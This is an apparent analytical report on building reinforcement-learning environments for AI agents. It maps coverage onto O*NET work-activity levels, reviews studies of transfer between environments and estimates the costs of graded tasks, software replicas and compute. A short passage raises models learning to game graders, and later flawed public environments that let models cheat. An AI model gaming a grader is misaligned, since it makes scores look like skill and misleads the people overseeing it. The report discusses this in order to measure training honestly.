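It is still useful to check whether a collection represents each IWA, because a model trained on a collection with no graded task under an IWA gets no direct practice in any of that IWA's work. Even fifty graded tasks under an IWA, however, are by themselves little evidence of how much of its work the model could do. The coarse levels are therefore better for finding what a collection lacks than for deciding how many environments it should contain.

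IWAs suit this purpose better than GWAs. If a vendor's only graded tasks were staffing forecasts, a check by GWA would find something under Making Decisions and Solving Problems and miss the lack of work on prices, diagnoses and legal decisions. A check by IWA would show those gaps, but not the lack of environments for tile setters and network administrators. One person can read all 332 IWAs in an afternoon, which is hardly practical with the 18,838 task statements.

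Some gaps don't matter to a lab that trains models for computer work. The four GWAs for physical activities, handling objects, controlling machines and operating vehicles contain 77 of the 332 IWAs, and few of these would need an office environment. Other gaps may be labelling errors. People and GPT-4o agreed poorly on IWAs in the Copilot study, so someone should check whether tasks that belong under an empty heading were put under a similar one. Checking by job family also helps, since a collection can reach nearly every GWA and still contain almost no legal work. Once a gap is confirmed, the DWAs and task statements beneath it are a better guide to what to build.

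## How far training in one environment carries over to other work

The right O*NET level for counting environments depends on transfer, meaning improvement on work the model has not trained on. Suppose a lab trains a model to order supplies for restaurants and laboratories, then tests it on orders for workshops. If the model does nearly as well as it would after training on workshop orders, the lab can treat the whole detailed work activity "Order materials, supplies, or equipment" as one unit. If it barely improves, each task statement needs its own graded tasks and perhaps its own environment.

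Published experiments show that training in one environment produces large gains on new graded tasks in that environment. Gains are smaller for similar work in different software and for the same activity in another occupation, and much of that evidence comes from companies that sell training data. For different activities, results range from useful gains to losses.

### New graded tasks in the same environment

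Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models in five environments: WebShop (a shopping benchmark), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a version of the game Minecraft), AlfWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a simple grid). They split the graded tasks in each environment into an easy set and a hard set, according to how well the untrained model did, and then trained on only one of them.

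After training on easy shopping tasks, the model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 77.5 on hard ones, up from 17.4. Training directly on hard tasks raised the score to 81.4, so training on easy tasks produced about 94% of that gain. The share was also 94% for BabyAI, 93% for AlfWorld, 76% for TextCraft and 64% for SearchQA. A builder may therefore not need graded tasks at every level of difficulty.

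These environments are narrow, whereas a spreadsheet replica can host staffing forecasts, company valuations and attendance records. Good transfer from easy shopping tasks to hard ones is weak evidence of transfer among those spreadsheet tasks.

Surge AI, a vendor of training data, tested a broader environment. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online retailer of computer parts, where the model works in customer support. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranties. The graded tasks range from looking up an order to checking whether the parts of a custom computer fit together. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks and tested it on 150 others. After training, it passed 36.8% of the test tasks, up from 25.4%.

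This is a substantial gain, but the trained model still failed almost two thirds of the new tasks, even in the environment it had trained in. Transfer can be strong, with scores rising as much on new tasks as on practised ones, and still leave a model far from competent. Mehta and colleagues went through the training tasks only once, so more training might have raised the score further.

### Similar work in different software

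Mehta and colleagues also tested their model on the retail part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. The retail part is set in a different shop, and the model's score there rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. The occupation and the activity stayed much the same while the company, its records and its tools changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that one environment can serve for several similar products.

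*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, includes a stage of general practice with software tools. The developers removed tasks that the model always or never solved, which left about 2,000 graded tasks for training. *Rufus-Air* reports that this stage raised the score on the same retail benchmark by 9.8 points, and on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, by 7.8 points. The retail gain is slightly larger than the one from Surge AI's support environment, although the practice was not specifically about customer support. The two projects used different models, so their gains are not strictly comparable, but both models may have mainly learned to call tools carefully.

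### Other occupations: Mercor's training runs

Mercor has published a series of results on professional work. As a vendor, it benefits if customers believe that a modest number of graded tasks will make a model better at many jobs. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody mentions customers who pay $2,000 per task and labs that might buy 50,000 tasks a month.

In the first run, Mercor's partner Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6 on 874 graded tasks in 50 worlds, none of which appear in the APEX-Agents benchmark. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report in *Expert data drives model performance* that the model's first-attempt pass rate on the benchmark nearly doubled from 3.8%, and that its pass rate on corporate law tasks tripled. The gains carried over to new companies and documents, but within the same three professions.

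Applied Compute then trained a newer model, GLM-4.7. Foody says that this run used 1,800 graded tasks and about $500,000 of compute, and that the score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model may have improved this much without learning much law. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) compared the trained model's attempts with those of the original model. The original often failed to open the right documents, sometimes kept repeating a broken command, and ran code in only 19% of attempts. The trained model ran code in 98% of attempts and needed 43 steps on average instead of 72. A model that can't find the right files will fail most legal assignments, so fixing that weakness alone could raise the score a great deal.

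In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested the same model on other benchmarks. On GDPval, where graders compare a model's work with a professional's, the share of wins and ties rose from 55.0% to 62.7%. On Toolathlon, which covers 32 applications, the score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. On APEX, an older Mercor benchmark that gives the model the right files and requires no tools, the score rose from 52.5% to 58.2%.

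On APEX, the trained model improved most in medicine and law, although its training covered only law, consulting and corporate finance. Its finance score slipped slightly, within the margin of error. In a medical task that Robinson examined, the original and trained models both chose the right kinds of tests, but the original left out details that the trained model included, such as some of the veins to scan. The trained model seems to have learned to be thorough, which is useful in any occupation.

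This kind of transfer complicates counting environments, because a model needs to learn only once to open the right files and keep the details. If these habits account for most of the gain in medicine, another 1,800 graded tasks from a fourth profession would bring much less transfer than the first 1,800 did. The run shows that a model can improve outside the occupations it trained in, but not that training in three professions is enough to teach it medicine.

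The measurements also have weaknesses. The GDPval figure comes from a single run and averages over 44 occupations, so it could combine large gains in some with none in others. For the comparison on APEX-Agents, Mercor ran the original and trained models in different harnesses (the software that passes a model's actions to its tools). Mercor considers the original model's harness more helpful, which would mean the comparison understates the gain. But the harness can affect scores substantially. In a later project, Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that repairing faults in the harness raised an untrained model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, roughly as much as one pass through the training tasks would have. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's newest version no longer rewards noncommittal answers,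 which implies that earlier scores included some credit for them.

Mercor published its fullest technical account for the later project, along with the training code and model weights. It trained Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, on 1,928 graded tasks, and the model's score on APEX-Agents rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Much of the gain remained when the model worked in a very different harness, writing code instead of calling Mercor's tools. Scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but did not change significantly on two tests of difficult academic questions.

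Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) covered far more occupations in *WorkGenesis*. Using O\*NET's information on 65 occupations, they had a language model search the web for real documents, write an assignment and a rubric based on each set of documents, and then attempt the assignment. If the attempt fell short because the assignment or rubric was faulty, the system repaired the faulty part and tried again. They used the 20,000 assignments, about 300 per occupation, to train a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Its score rose from 13.4% to 25.2% on APEX-Agents and from 15.0% to 25.2% on the main part of JobBench, a benchmark of work that professionals want to delegate.

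This was supervised training on attempts by the stronger GLM-5.2, so some of the gain may come from imitating a better model. Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of assignments from 5,000 to 20,000 and found that more were generally better. They did not compare training on 65 occupations with training on, say, 20, so the study doesn't show how many occupations a lab needs to cover.

None of these experiments isolates transfer of the same activity to a new occupation, the kind of transfer that matters most for DWAs. Robinson's medical example comes close, since lawyers and doctors both write detailed reports, but the medical tasks differed from the training tasks in many other ways.

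### Different activities

Xi and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer between unlike environments. They trained a model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost from this training.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
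| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others, about 8% as much. It lost points in five of the 20 combinations of a training environment and a different test environment.

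Training in SearchQA improved the WebShop score more than the SearchQA score. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole instruction into the search bar, and practice with a search engine taught it to search for the key details instead. Sorting these environments by subject would probably have put the quiz and the shop in different groups, even though both require choosing good search terms.

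Training in BabyAI lowered the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. A feature that a builder added for convenience can therefore prevent transfer that the work itself might have allowed.

A lab can cover more work by adding environments, even if transfer between them is weak. When Xi and colleagues trained their WebShop model further in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained only there. Its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. The lab still has to build each environment, but the model keeps most of what it learned in the earlier ones.

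*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in several domains in which scores rose in the training domain but fell in unseen environments as training continued. If this is common, training a model for longer to master one kind of work could undo some of its early gains on other work.

Mehta and colleagues found much stronger transfer. After their model trained in a customer support environment, its score on Toolathlon rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. This gain was about 60% as large as its gain on new tasks in the training environment. Toolathlon includes work very different from customer support, such as grading students' assignments and managing servers. The model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10 before training.

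Several differences could explain why this figure is so much higher than Xi and colleagues' 8%. GLM 4.6 is about 50 times as large as the biggest model in their study. A simulated company also has more in common with other business software than a grid world has with a shop. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism of their environment and the quality of its rubrics, but they leave comparisons with simplified versions to future work. They also conclude that the gains were broadest on tasks with a similar structure, such as retrieving data in several steps, rather than a similar subject. That would favour grouping work by activity instead of by occupation. However, their breakdown by category gives only the trained model's scores, so the low score for monitoring computer systems (13.3%) could reflect either poor transfer or harder tasks.

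Mathematics was among the first subjects for this kind of training, but opinions differ on how well it transfers. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds strong transfer for mathematics, code and science, and very little for abstract logic. It attributes the difference to how much of each subject appears in the text models first learn from.

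Both could be right, because they may be thinking of different kinds of work. The survey's examples are of transfer from school mathematics to olympiad problems and difficult science questions. The founder works in an industry that increasingly wants models to file expense reports and update customer records, and solving equations gives no practice in using a customer database. There is also some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. *AgentMercury* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model improved at mathematics, coding and scientific computing after training on synthetic business tasks. Its score on a telecom benchmark barely changed, from 92.5% to 91.9%, although it had little room to improve.

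### More environments with the same amount of training

A lab with a fixed budget can build many graded tasks in each of a few environments, or a few tasks in each of many environments. To find out which produces more transfer, researchers have to vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training constant.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training environments, using 200 visual puzzles and games, from mini sudoku to poker. They set 30 aside for testing and gave every model 7,680 training samples, so a model trained in all 170 remaining environments saw about 45 samples from each, and one trained in 30 of them saw 256 from each. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's scores in the 30 test environments.

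| Training | Puzzles with one step | Games with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30, drawn evenly from human-defined categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30, selected by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Selecting environments well made a difference, while using nearly six times as many made little. For the selection in the last row, Zhu and colleagues collected 40 attempts in each environment and had GPT-5 break them down into small abilities, such as identifying a target's position. They then picked environments one at a time, scoring an environment higher if it required abilities that the set didn't yet cover and lower if it closely resembled one already chosen. An environment also scored lower if training in it would push the model's weights in the opposite direction from training in another. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 main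 abilities.

The human-defined categories in this experiment are like O\*NET's headings in a plan for covering the economy. Drawing evenly from them did no better than using everything, which is a reason to doubt that one environment from each DWA would be a particularly good selection. But the result may not carry over from visual puzzles to office work. In a separate comparison, mixing environments lowered scores by 10.7% when the model received images and by only 1.3% when it received the same information as text.

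Two studies of text-based problems suggest that training on a wider variety helps with other work, though neither is conclusive. *Forge* (2026) compares training on 3 types of optimisation problem with training on 10, using correspondingly less data for each of the 10. The average score on other kinds of work was 53.0 with 3 types and 53.6 with 10. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a model learned more mathematics from 20,000 synthetic programming problems in four environments than from 25,000 real contest problems. The cause could be either the number of environments or the source of the problems, since both changed.

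Developers of large models nevertheless train in many environments at once. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest MiMo-V2.6 model, using several harnesses and tasks in coding, general office work, visual work and cybersecurity. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) states that varying the tasks and the harness improves generalization. Scores rose steadily in all four domains, but this is not evidence of transfer because the model trained in all of them.

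Training on many kinds of work may also teach a model to figure out what the grader will accept. This could help with a purchase order and a legal memo alike, so it may earn more reward than skill at either one. The model's scores on new graded tasks would then rise even if it had learned nothing about purchasing or law, and this would look like transfer. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to models gaming the grader as the most important quality of an environment.

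### A transfer test based on O*NET's levels

No published experiment seems to group its tests by O\*NET level. The *WorkGenesis* assignments come closest, because they were built starting from O\*NET occupations, but Zhu and colleagues report results by benchmark. An experiment designed to compare the levels would train a model on part of a DWA, IWA or GWA and test it on the rest.

Researchers could start with about 20 DWAs that are mostly computer work and have at least ten task statements each. "Order materials, supplies, or equipment", which has 75 statements, would be a good candidate. The researchers would set aside a third of the statements in each DWA for testing. They would then train five copies of the same model, with equal compute and equal numbers of graded tasks, and test every copy on the reserved statements.

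| What the copy trains on | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| The test statements, using separate graded tasks | What direct training achieves |
| Other statements in the same DWA | Transfer within a DWA |
| Other DWAs in the same IWA | Transfer within an IWA |
| Other IWAs in the same GWA | Transfer within a GWA |
| Other GWAs | The effect of general habits, such as opening the right files |

The last copy, trained on other GWAs, is essential because Mercor's results suggest that a model can gain a lot from general habits alone. Suppose this copy scores 30% on the test statements and the directly trained copy scores 60%, so direct training adds 30 points over general practice. If the copy trained on the same DWA scores 54%, it gains 24 of those 30 points, or 80%. If the copy trained on the same IWA scores 39%, it gains only 9 points, or 30%. With these results, the DWA would be a reasonable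 unit and the IWA would be too broad. If even the copy trained on the same DWA scored barely above 30%, a lab would have to cover each statement separately. If the copy trained on other GWAs scored close to 60%, the choice of O\*NET level to count would hardly matter.

The researchers would have to control for software, since statements in the same DWA may use the same programs. They could build two replicas for each kind of work, such as two purchasing systems with different screens and commands, and test each copy of the model both in the system it was trained on and in the other. They would also need to keep near-identical statements in the same set, training or test. If one of the two personnel forecasts were used for training and the other for testing, practice on nearly the same task would look like transfer between occupations. Professionals who had not written the training rubrics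 should grade a sample of the work, to check that a copy had not merely learned what the graders accept.

*GDPevo* (2026) already has part of this structure. It contains 24 groups of business tasks, such as procurement, loan decisions and patient transfers. Each group has one environment, with five tasks to learn from and five to test on, so it measures improvement within an environment. Testing a model on the other groups too would show transfer between kinds of work, but five test tasks per group are too few to measure it precisely. Mercor found that scores on 480 tasks can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs. In the example above, the difference between 80% and 60% transfer is only 6 points, so the experiment would need repeated runs and several hundred test tasks for each level.

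Cost is probably the main obstacle. Foody puts the compute for the GLM-4.7 run at $500,000, so five training runs for each of 20 DWAs would cost $50 million. Training a model of the size that Xi and colleagues used would be far cheaper, but the results might not hold for larger models. In Mercor's latest project, a 35-billion-parameter model's gains carried over to a new harness noticeably better than the 397-billion-parameter model's did.

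## How the estimate changes with the level chosen

Until someone runs such an experiment, anyone estimating the total has to assume how far training carries over. No published study seems to include a calculation of how much this assumption matters, so the simple one below is an illustration. It combines official counts and reported prices with several assumed quantities.

If each O\*NET entry gets one environment, the count is 41 for generalized work activities (GWAs), 332 for intermediate work activities (IWAs), 2,087 for detailed work activities (DWAs) and 18,838 for task statements. The count for task statements is about 460 times the count for GWAs.

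### Graded tasks, prices and purchases

Suppose each unit needs 300 graded tasks. This is plausible for a single environment, since Barber and Denain mention hundreds for one application replica. Several of their interviewees said a graded task costs $200 to $2,000. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gives 50,000 a month as an example of what certain leading labs might buy from Mercor. The table applies these figures to each level.

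| Unit | Environments | Graded tasks at 300 per unit | Price at $200 to $2,000 each | Time at 50,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWA | 41 | 12,300 | $2.5 million to $25 million | About a week |
| IWA | 332 | 99,600 | $20 million to $199 million | Two months |
| DWA | 2,087 | 626,100 | $125 million to $1.25 billion | About a year |
| Task statement | 18,838 | 5.65 million | $1.1 billion to $11.3 billion | Nine years |

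Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A billion dollars buys 500,000 graded tasks at $2,000 each, or 5 million at $200 each. That would cover most of the DWA total at the higher price, or most of the task statement total at the lower one.

The price range leaves out some extremes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought $20,000 possible but rare, and Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000 for Mercor. Foody bases the price on the expert's time. A graded task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any margin. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet The Information that Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, the task would sell for about $2,240, close to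 the $2,000 that Foody mentions for legal work.

Prices also depend on exclusivity. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A lab could cover the same units for much less by sharing its graded tasks with competitors. If every lab ordered its own, the industry would pay for the same units several times.

The purchase rate is harder to accept. At $2,000 each, 50,000 graded tasks a month would cost $100 million a month, or $600 million over six months. According to 茄子's article, Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. No single lab can have bought at that rate and price for the whole period, because that would have left almost no revenue from the other labs. Foody also reports 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter. At ten hours per graded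 task, that is enough for about 83,000 tasks a month across all customers, so one lab buying 50,000 would use 60% of those hours.

Labs buy from several vendors, so 50,000 a month may still be realistic for a large lab. At 10,000 a month, a lab would need about five years to reach the DWA total and 47 years to reach the task statement total.

### Why a fixed number per unit misleads

The table gives every unit 300 graded tasks, regardless of how many task statements it covers. An average DWA covers about nine task statements, so each statement gets about 33 graded tasks. An average GWA covers 459 statements, which leaves fewer than one graded task for each. The GWA total is low partly because of the assumption that a model can learn hundreds of duties by practicing only some of them.

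A better calculation lets the number of graded tasks grow with the breadth of the unit. Let M be the number of task statements, U the number of units, and k the number of graded tasks that one statement would need on its own. An average unit contains M/U statements, and the total is

Total = U × k × (M/U)^β.

The exponent β describes how much extra practice a broader unit needs. Doubling the number of statements in a unit multiplies the graded tasks it needs by 2^β. At β = 1, the tasks also double because practice on one statement doesn't transfer to the others. The number of units then cancels out, and the total is M × k at every level. At β = 0, the tasks don't increase because practice on one statement is enough for the whole unit, and the total is U × k, as in the first table. At β = 0.5, the tasks increase by a factor of about 1.4.

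The next table again sets k at 300.

| Unit | Statements per unit | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWA | 459 | 12,300 | 264,000 | 5.65 million |
| IWA | 57 | 99,600 | 750,000 | 5.65 million |
| DWA | 9 | 626,100 | 1.88 million | 5.65 million |
| Task statement | 1 | 5.65 million | 5.65 million | 5.65 million |
| Largest total divided by smallest | | About 460 | About 21 | 1 |

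At β = 0.5, a DWA needs about 900 graded tasks and a GWA about 6,400. The price of covering all 41 GWAs rises from at most $25 million to $53–527 million, and the purchase takes five months instead of a week. The choice of level still matters, but much less than one would expect from the number of entries at each level.

Every row covers the same work, so a given model and training method can have only one true total. The rows differ because each assumes that transfer stops at a different point. Choosing DWAs means assuming that practice carries over between statements in the same DWA, to a degree set by β, but never between DWAs. Choosing GWAs means assuming that it carries over just as well between any two statements in the same GWA, such as one about ordering tiles and one about diagnosing a disease.

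Transfer probably weakens gradually instead, which would mean a different β at each step up the hierarchy. Suppose β is 0.3 for the statements within a DWA, 0.6 for the DWAs within an IWA, and 0.9 for the IWAs within a GWA. The calculation then goes as follows:

- A DWA with 9 statements needs 300 × 9^0.3, or about 580 graded tasks.
- An IWA with 6.3 DWAs needs 580 × 6.3^0.6, or about 1,750.
- A GWA with 8.1 IWAs needs 1,750 × 8.1^0.9, or about 11,500.
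- All 41 GWAs together need about 470,000.

This version doesn't require choosing a level, but it requires three values of β, and the ones used here are invented. In the published experiments, transfer was strong within an environment and usually weaker outside it. This fits the idea that β rises with breadth, but the experiments don't provide values for β.

The formula also treats all units at a level as the same size, although the DWA "Estimate labor requirements" has five task statements and "Evaluate student work" has 115. At β = 0.5, these two would need about 670 and 3,200 graded tasks, for a total of about 3,900. Two DWAs with the average of 60 statements each would need about 4,650. Using averages therefore overstates the total somewhat whenever β is between 0 and 1.

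### How many graded tasks one statement needs

Every total is proportional to k, and 300 may be far too high per task statement. O\*NET has about 20 statements per occupation, so this would mean about 6,000 per occupation. The training projects described earlier used far fewer. *WorkGenesis* had about 300 assignments per occupation, or 15 per statement. Mercor's latest run used 1,928 graded tasks for three professions, or roughly 30 per statement if those professions have the average number of statements.

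With k at 15, the bottom row of the table falls from 5.65 million graded tasks to about 283,000, which would cost $57 million to $565 million. But the models in both projects still failed about three quarters of the APEX-Agents test tasks, so the projects show how much practice produces a noticeable gain. Competence presumably takes more. The right k depends on how reliable the model has to be. A lab that wants a 90% success rate will need more graded tasks, and harder ones, than one satisfied with 25%.

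Leaving out the 43.9% of statements that fail the physical gate reduces the bottom row to about 3.2 million environments, at 300 per statement. At β = 0, the same correction doesn't change the count for a GWA with at least one digital statement, because that GWA would still be assigned 300 environments.

### Application replicas that many units share

The prices above cover graded tasks but not the software in which they run. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a website replica often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000.

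If every unit needed its own replica, the replicas would cost $0.8 million to $12 million for GWAs and $377 million to $5.7 billion for task statements. But units can share replicas, as the bankers, consultants and lawyers in APEX-Agents do. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor acquired Deeptune, a startup, this year. If 500 replicas are enough for most of the economy's computer work, they would cost $10 million to $150 million whichever level one counts.

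This cost would add only about 1% to the price of 5.65 million graded tasks. With 12,300 graded tasks, however, the replicas would cost several times as much as the tasks, and each would host only 25 tasks on average. A lab is unlikely to pay for an accurate copy of Slack for only 25 tasks, which is another reason to doubt the lowest total.

Replicas also last longer than graded tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe them as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models, whereas graded tasks eventually become too easy. Over several generations of models, graded tasks would probably make up a growing share of total cost. But replicas of products that change often would need updating, and none of the reported prices seem to include this work.

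Five hundred separate replicas might not be enough, because much office work moves between programs. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do professional work, describes two models that each trained on 1,000 examples, one in environments with a single service and the other in environments that combined several. On AutomationBench, a test of work across applications, the first model succeeded 12.8% of the time and the second 33.3%. Combined environments need consistent data, so that a customer in the mail program also exists in the sales database. Kourabi and Patel note that builders can combine finished replicas, for example by connecting Slack, a browser and a code editor so that someone can request a new feature while the model is still programming.

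The balance between environments and graded tasks affects learning as well as cost. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that varied the two separately while training small models on mathematics and programming. By its fitted curves, doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the avoidable error, doubling the number of tasks removes 16%, and doubling the attempts at each task removes 7%. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no gain. A model trained on 300,000 graded tasks in a handful of environments might therefore learn less than the formula suggests, since the formula counts only the tasks. The exponents of the fitted curves can't serve as values of β, because they describe how quickly results improve.

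### Compute for each graded task

Practice also takes computing power, which could cost more than the graded tasks themselves. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) of Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimate this cost at $2,400 per graded task. They value the computing power at what it could earn elsewhere, using the price of xAI's model Grok 4, $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). An attempt at a difficult graded task took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. At that length, one attempt costs $7.50, so 64 attempts in a training run cost $480, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400.

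They argue from this that labs should pay more for graded tasks, because spending $100 on a poor one would waste most of the $2,400 in compute. They therefore predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize would profit from this change, since it makes expensive environments by hand, but the argument depends on whether compute costs that much and whether a higher price buys a better graded task, not on who makes the argument.

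Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on environments, had independently suggested that spending on an environment could reasonably be of the same order of magnitude as the compute used to train on it. In the comments on that essay, Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the Mechanize forecast but thought it might overstate average spending by a factor of ten or more, partly because labs also train on many smaller tasks that take fewer tokens, and partly because the price labs charge customers can easily be three times what the computing power costs them. Greenblatt also expected total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on compute, because labs can order more chips through an established industry but can't expand skilled environment-building as quickly. Greenblatt found the higher prices more plausible for a few high-quality environments.

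Greenblatt's figures were 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per graded task. Five runs of 64 attempts make 320, which is within Greenblatt's range, so the disagreement is mainly about the cost of an attempt.

Xiaomi's published costs provide a check. The $2.6 million run in *MiMo-V2.6* trained the larger model for at least 30 steps, with 1,568 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt. That is at most $55 each time a graded task came up, or $3.45 per attempt. The table extends all three figures to 320 attempts.

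| Basis | Cost per attempt | Cost of 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues' forecast | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | $0.10 to $1 | $32 to $320 |
| Xiaomi's larger model | At most $3.45 | At most about $1,100 |

Xiaomi's figure includes grading the attempts and updating the model, which the Mechanize calculation leaves out. Its attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, which, at least in this run, was still close to the August 2025 length and far from 500,000. Mercor's GLM-4.7 run suggests a similar cost, since $500,000 of compute for 1,800 graded tasks is about $278 per task, or about $1,400 per task for five such runs. Both results fall between the two sides, although a larger model or longer assignments would raise the cost.

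The price forecast of a few thousand dollars also seems to have been partly right. Foody's figure of $2,000 for legal work is close to it, but most of Barber and Denain's range is lower.

At $2,400 per graded task, compute would cost $1.5 billion for 626,100 tasks and $13.6 billion for 5.65 million. At Greenblatt's lowest figure, compute for 5.65 million tasks would cost only about $180 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The largest labs could therefore afford even the highest total over several years, if they can find enough experts to write the graded tasks.

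### Environment counts from published training runs

Xiaomi reports "thousands of environments" for general professional work. For each one, an AI agent plans a workspace and chooses the software. Other agents create the files and fill the databases, and another checks that names, dates and totals agree. A further agent then explores the finished workspace and writes graded tasks for it. Each environment resembles one of Mercor's worlds, and many can use the same imitation software.

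"Thousands" is about the number of DWAs, but Xiaomi may not have covered them. General tool use made up only 12% of the graded tasks in the run, while coding made up 68%. Xiaomi started from common professional tasks and doesn't report how they are distributed across O\*NET's activities.

The company General Reasoning had 147 environments with 2,201,439 graded tasks, and its model trained on 30,509 of those tasks (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026, *Avalon-M1*). The table compares these figures with those of other projects. The figures for EnvScaler, which generates environments automatically, come from *EnvSched* (2026). Those for WorkBorne, which builds graded tasks from collections of work documents, come from *Work Agents*.

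| Project | Environments | Graded tasks | Graded tasks per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon-M1, available | 147 | 2,201,439 | About 15,000 |
| Avalon-M1, practised | 147 | 30,509 | 208 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | About 7,000 | 37 |
| WorkBorne | 1,061 document collections | 7,882 | 7 |

Avalon-M1 practised an average of 208 graded tasks per environment, which is reasonably close to the assumed 300. But the training software chose environments according to how quickly the model's scores were changing, so some got much more practice than others. Many of the environments also concern finance, machine learning and software, and a similar number of tasks per environment might be too few for more varied work.

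The 2.2 million available graded tasks would have cost at least $440 million at the prices Barber and Denain report. General Reasoning presumably paid far less, since it built many environments itself and took others from public collections. Automatic methods can produce graded tasks very cheaply when a program can check the answer. Kourabi and Patel describe a process that started with 450,000 code changes from public repositories and kept 21,336 usable tasks, about 5%. The price range in the first table may therefore be too high for programming. Foody argues that most professional work still needs people, because a model can't reliably write a rubric for mistakes it makes itself.

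Zarov and colleagues found problems with nearly all the public environments they used, such as incomplete instructions and ways for the model to cheat, and repairing them took significant work. A published count of graded tasks can therefore be much higher than the number a lab could train on immediately.

Published runs use tens of thousands of graded tasks. Avalon-M1 trained on 30,509, Xiaomi's run could have used up to about 47,000 in its first 30 steps, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 24,667 for coding. Each of these numbers is larger than the estimate of 12,300 for generalized work activities but less than 1% of the 5.65 million for task statements. The comparison doesn't show that 12,300 would be enough, because none of these projects tried to cover the whole economy.

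### Measured and assumed inputs

The inputs rest on very different evidence, and some affect the result far more than others.

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at each level | 41 to 18,838 | O\*NET's files |
| Price of a graded task | $200 to $2,000 | Interviews with vendors and labs |
| Purchases per month | 50,000 | A vendor's example |
| Price of a replica | $20,000 to $300,000 | An analyst's report and one interviewee |
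| Compute for 320 attempts | $32 to $2,400 | Two estimates and one lab's costs |
| Number of replicas | 500 | Assumption |
| Graded tasks per statement (k) | 300 | Assumption; published projects suggest at least 15 |
| Exponent for breadth (β) | 0 to 1 | Assumption |

Only the first row is a true count. The price can change the cost of the graded tasks by a factor of 10, and lowering k from 300 to 15 changes it by a factor of 20. The choice of level can change it by a factor of 460 if β is 0, but has no effect if β is 1. Measuring β would therefore narrow the estimate much more than a better survey of prices would.

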